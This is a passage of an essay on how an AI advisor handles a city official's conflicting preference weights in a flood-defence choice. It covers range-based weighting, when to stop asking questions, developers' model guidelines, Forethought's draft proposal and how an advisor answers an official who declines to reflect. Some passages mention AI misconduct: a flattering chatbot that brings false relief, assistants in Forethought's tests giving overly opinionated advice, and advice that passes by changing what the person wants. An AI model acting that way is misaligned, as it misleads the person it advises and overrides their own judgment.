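Their model also implies that an advisor without memory can do best by starting out more opinionated than the investor. With p at 0.8, an advisor at 0.9 causes a smaller loss than one at 0.7 (0.012 against 0.017), although both are equally far from 0.8, because the more extreme recommendation is easier to interpret. But this works only if the investor knows how the advisor leans and corrects for it. It would be dangerous in the flood case, where an official who doesn't know that the advisor leans towards safety would receive slanted advice.

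### Working with ranges instead of exact weights

The official may be unable to name an exact price but be sure that it lies between $8m and $12m. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) reviews methods that use such statements directly. The principal can give a range, or just a ranking, and the analyst considers every set of weights that fits. One option *dominates* another if it scores at least as well under all of those weights. Plan A dominates the other two if the official says the price is more than $11m, and Plan C does if the official says it is less than $9m. In either case, the advisor can stop asking about the price.

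Between $8m and $12m, no plan dominates, with wetland again worth $67m for all 500 hectares.

| Plan | Worth at $8m per death | Worth at $12m per death | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $160m | $240m | $29m |
| B | $179m | $227m | $13m |
| C | $189m | $205m | $35m |

The last column shows how much better another plan could turn out to be. To choose a plan without asking more questions, the advisor needs a *decision rule*, and common rules give different answers. Choosing the plan with the highest possible worth gives A, choosing the one with the best worst case gives C, and minimizing the largest possible loss gives B. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that members of a group may insist on whichever rule supports their favorite option, and recommend agreeing on the rule in advance. An AI advisor that picked a rule without telling the person would be making a hidden choice, as it would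 if it filled in missing weights.

The largest possible loss is useful for deciding whether to keep asking questions. If the city would otherwise build B, further questions about the price of a death can gain it at most $13m. Salo and Hämäläinen describe the general principle as balancing the expected loss from imprecise weights against the effort of making them more precise. If that effort is great enough, it is best to stop before the weights are exact. They don't expect analysts to calculate the best stopping point, because specifying the necessary probabilities would take more work than asking the questions.

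Ranges also have drawbacks. The principal has to give two numbers instead of one, and the advisor learns little from very wide ranges. Working harder to narrow some ranges than others can also disadvantage an option. Suppose the advisor pins down the dollar value of a death but leaves the value of the wetland anywhere from zero to $100m. A rule based on worst cases will then count the wetland as worthless, which hurts Plan C most. Salo and Hämäläinen therefore recommend being equally thorough about all goals, at least when a decision rule rather than dominance will settle the choice.

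They also distinguish two ways of dealing with contradictions. An advisor can let the official answer freely and then ask which answers to change, or it can show before each question which answers would be consistent with the earlier ones. The second method spares the official embarrassment, but with it the advisor would never have heard about the $15m. It suits an official who wants to finish a consistent set of weights, but it defeats the purpose of a consistency check.

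### When to stop

Practitioners usually decide when to stop without any of this arithmetic. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, calls a model *requisite* when its form and content are sufficient to resolve the problem. His two signs of this are that working on the model no longer produces new intuitions and that the decision maker's initial unease has gone.

Phillips's first published case shows how much can remain unsettled at that point. In the early 1980s, the managing director of a British manufacturer wanted to redesign a product that had nearly killed a user. The product brought in 70% of the company's revenue, and the board had rejected every change over 11 months. Phillips built a decision tree with the managing director and his team, and it favored the new design. Board members disputed several of the probabilities and financial values, so the managing director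 tried out their figures at the meeting. The old design came out ahead only if three changes to the figures were made together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new design that day without agreeing on the numbers.

The flood official could stop for the same reason. If the official says an averted death is worth "somewhere around $14m, maybe $16m", Plan A wins throughout that range, whether the official keeps the ratio of cost to wetland or the ratio of deaths to wetland. If the official says $11m, Plan A wins with the first ratio and Plan B with the second, so the advisor has a reason to also ask about the wetland.

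The disappearance of unease is a less reliable sign. Phillips describes another client, Robb Wilmot of the computer company ICL, who tried out different assumptions about how to allocate £200m and suddenly announced, "Now I know what to do." Phillips never learned what Wilmot decided, and doesn't think it matters. That is reasonable for a consultant who wants clients to think clearly, but a flattering chatbot also produces relief. And an official who typed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without a second thought feels no unease to begin with, so would pass this test without being asked any questions.

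An AI advisor can combine the two approaches. It should stop asking questions when no plausible answer would change the plan, when the remaining gain no longer justifies the effort, or when the official wants to stop. New insights from the official are a reason to continue even after the calculated result has stopped changing, because they may include a goal that isn't in the table.

### What developers tell their models

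On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made a major revision to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version is based on faithfulness to human intent, which requires models to understand what people intend and value instead of following instructions literally. Under the new version, models should also help users make their own decisions.

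Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that when a user compares job offers, the model may apply priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. The model can do this without asking a question. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, under the revised document the model should check with the person when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection.

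An older version came even closer to the sensitivity test. In its list of risks, OpenAI (2025) told the model to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for helpfulness that reflects care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than naive instruction-following. It also calls for Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, without hedging everything. The first aim is a reason to ask the official about the $15m, and the second is a reason to ask once and accept the answer.

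Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, partly because training a model on a narrow behavior often affects its broader understanding of itself. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, which might teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule to always question how people weigh their priorities might similarly teach a model to distrust their judgment, though nobody appears to have tested this.

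Both companies thus hold that good advice takes more than literal obedience, and both leave the decision with the user. It is harder to decide how likely a change of mind must be before the model should raise the possibility. Almost any official "might not endorse" a weight after enough questioning, so the phrase could justify one question or 50. thezvi complains that many of the new Model Spec's examples have obvious answers and are little help with hard cases, and the job offers example fits that complaint. Few people would object to a visible assumption that they can correct, but it is harder to know what to do when someone has explicitly stated a priority and also said something that conflicts with it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow even the clear instructions.

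### Forethought's proposal

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* offers draft text for such documents. The research organization Forethought published it in April 2026 as an exploratory note based on a couple of days' work. Under the draft, a model should give a recommendation once it has enough context, and should challenge how a user has framed a decision more readily when the stakes are high and the frame seems narrow. The proposed test is "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" The model should also say openly when it is raising a separate point that the user didn't ask about.

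The note's author also tried four prompts on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and compared the actual replies with the hoped-for ones. The first prompt came from the head of an AI company whose safety team wanted to pause development. The assistants mostly wrote detailed strategic analyses and rarely asked whether the decision process was adequate. The author rated this "fairly bad". They also gave overly opinionated advice to an executive dividing computing power among teams. They did better with a product manager who wanted a new career. A couple of them mentioned a valuable but politically unrewarding pandemic bill to a Senate aide, though only in passing.

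This evidence is weak because one person judged a handful of replies against a personal ideal, and the companies have since released newer models. Still, it suggests that assistants can start analyzing a question when they should check it first, as an advisor does when it scores the flood plans to two decimal places without mentioning the $15m.

Forethought's ideal replies ask too many questions. The reply to the head of the AI company asks 11, including "how are you doing?" The answers to some of them could clearly change such a large decision, but a tired person may answer the easiest and ignore the rest. The draft warns that unwanted questions are annoying, though this is the author's impression rather than a measured result.

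Under the draft, the model should also consider how receptive the user is likely to be. This is sensible and polite, but it means that the people who are surest of themselves will be challenged least. The thank-you test also shares a weakness with reflective endorsement, because advice could pass it by changing what the person wants. For the flood official, evidence of a specific conflict is a better reason to ask a question than a prediction that the official will be grateful.

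### Three replies to the official

The official has given the three weights and asked which plan to build. The advisor could send any of these replies.

| Stance | Reply |
|---|---|
| Accepting | "Plan C ranks first on your weights, with 0.57. Plan B has 0.55 and Plan A has 0.50." |
| Accepting, with the implication disclosed | "Plan C ranks first on your weights, which value an averted death at about $8.3m. Plan B would rank first above about $9.2m, and Plan A above about $10.4m. C averts 4 deaths and A averts 20, but C costs $90m less and keeps all the wetland." |
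| Reflective | "Plan C ranks first on your weights, which value an averted death at about $8.3m. You told the council $15m, and at that price Plan A would probably rank first. Would you like to keep the weights, change them, or reconsider the $15m? If you'd rather not go into it, C stands." |

The accepting reply is accurate and takes a few seconds to read. It is enough if the official set the weights carefully with these ranges in mind and already knows what they imply, but even then the second reply takes only a little longer to read. For a decision of this size, the accepting reply alone is hard to justify.

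The second reply leaves the official to notice the problem. If half of the officials whose considered value is $15m see the $8.3m and correct it, the expected worth in the earlier calculation is about $217m, roughly halfway between the results of accepting the weights and asking. The advisor can give this reply knowing nothing about the official beyond the weights, so it is a good default when there is no evidence of a conflict.

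The reflective reply is the best of the three because the official's own statements conflict and the plan depends on which one prevails. It includes a recommendation, so the official doesn't have to answer to get help. It gives the source of the $15m and leaves open whether that figure is the mistake. It says "probably" because the $15m doesn't settle the wetland's value.

Its weakness is that it reveals which price leads to which plan, so an official who already wants Plan A can name $15m to get it. Asking about the price before showing the ranking would avoid this, but only an official who has agreed to a fuller check should have to wait for the ranking.

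### Stakes, reversibility and other people

The value of asking grows in proportion to the stakes. If every effect in the flood table were a thousandth as large, the $14m would become $14,000, which still justifies asking one question but perhaps not spending an afternoon on questions. When the stakes are high, the advisor can also suggest changes to the process, such as consulting an ecologist or taking another week, as Forethought recommends.

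Asking early is worth less when the decision can be reversed. Suppose the city could start on Plan C and switch to Plan A within a year at an extra cost of $10m. An official who later settled on $15m would then lose $10m by starting with C, instead of $83m, and the value of asking before work starts, compared with accepting the weights, would fall from $33m to $4m. But this assumes somebody raises the issue within the year. The advisor could therefore skip the question while the official is drafting and ask it before the city signs a contract it can't cancel.

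If engineers can't restore a drained marsh, the city could later switch from C to A but not back, which is a reason to be surer before choosing A. But deaths in a flood while the city waits are irreversible too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a similar preference for reversible approaches in agents that act for users, and an instruction to disclose irreversible actions. An advisor should likewise tell the official which parts of each plan can't be undone, without assuming that the reversible option is safer.

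The official's annoyance at being asked counts for less when other people bear the consequences, because residents of the floodplain have no say in whether the official answers. That justifies asking sooner and showing the council the implied price. It doesn't give the advisor authority to choose a different price, since the residents didn't elect the advisor either.

### An official who declines

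If the official replies, "Just give me the ranking," the advisor should give it, with Plan C first, and not raise the $15m again unless something new comes up. This applies even if the official agreed to checks earlier.

In Forethought's example of the executive, the ideal reply suggests a more careful process. When the executive answers that there is no time, the assistant accepts this and recommends more computing power for safety research, admitting that it is partly thinking of the benefit to society. The executive rejects the recommendation and asks for help explaining a minimal allocation. The assistant states one disagreement, then helps to explain the allocation honestly. The assistant is right to help, but its recommendation goes further than the reflective stance because it argues for a particular priority. With the flood official, an advisor could stop after mentioning the conflict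 once.

The official's choice not to reflect also doesn't oblige the advisor to mislead anyone else. If the official asks it to write the report to the council, the report should state the weights and the $8.3m they imply, because the council members will rely on it and haven't declined to reflect. The advisor can tell the official beforehand that it intends to include the figure. If the official wants the report to leave the figure out and say that the city values each averted death at $15m, the advisor should refuse to write that claim, because the plan it recommended is based on $8.3m.
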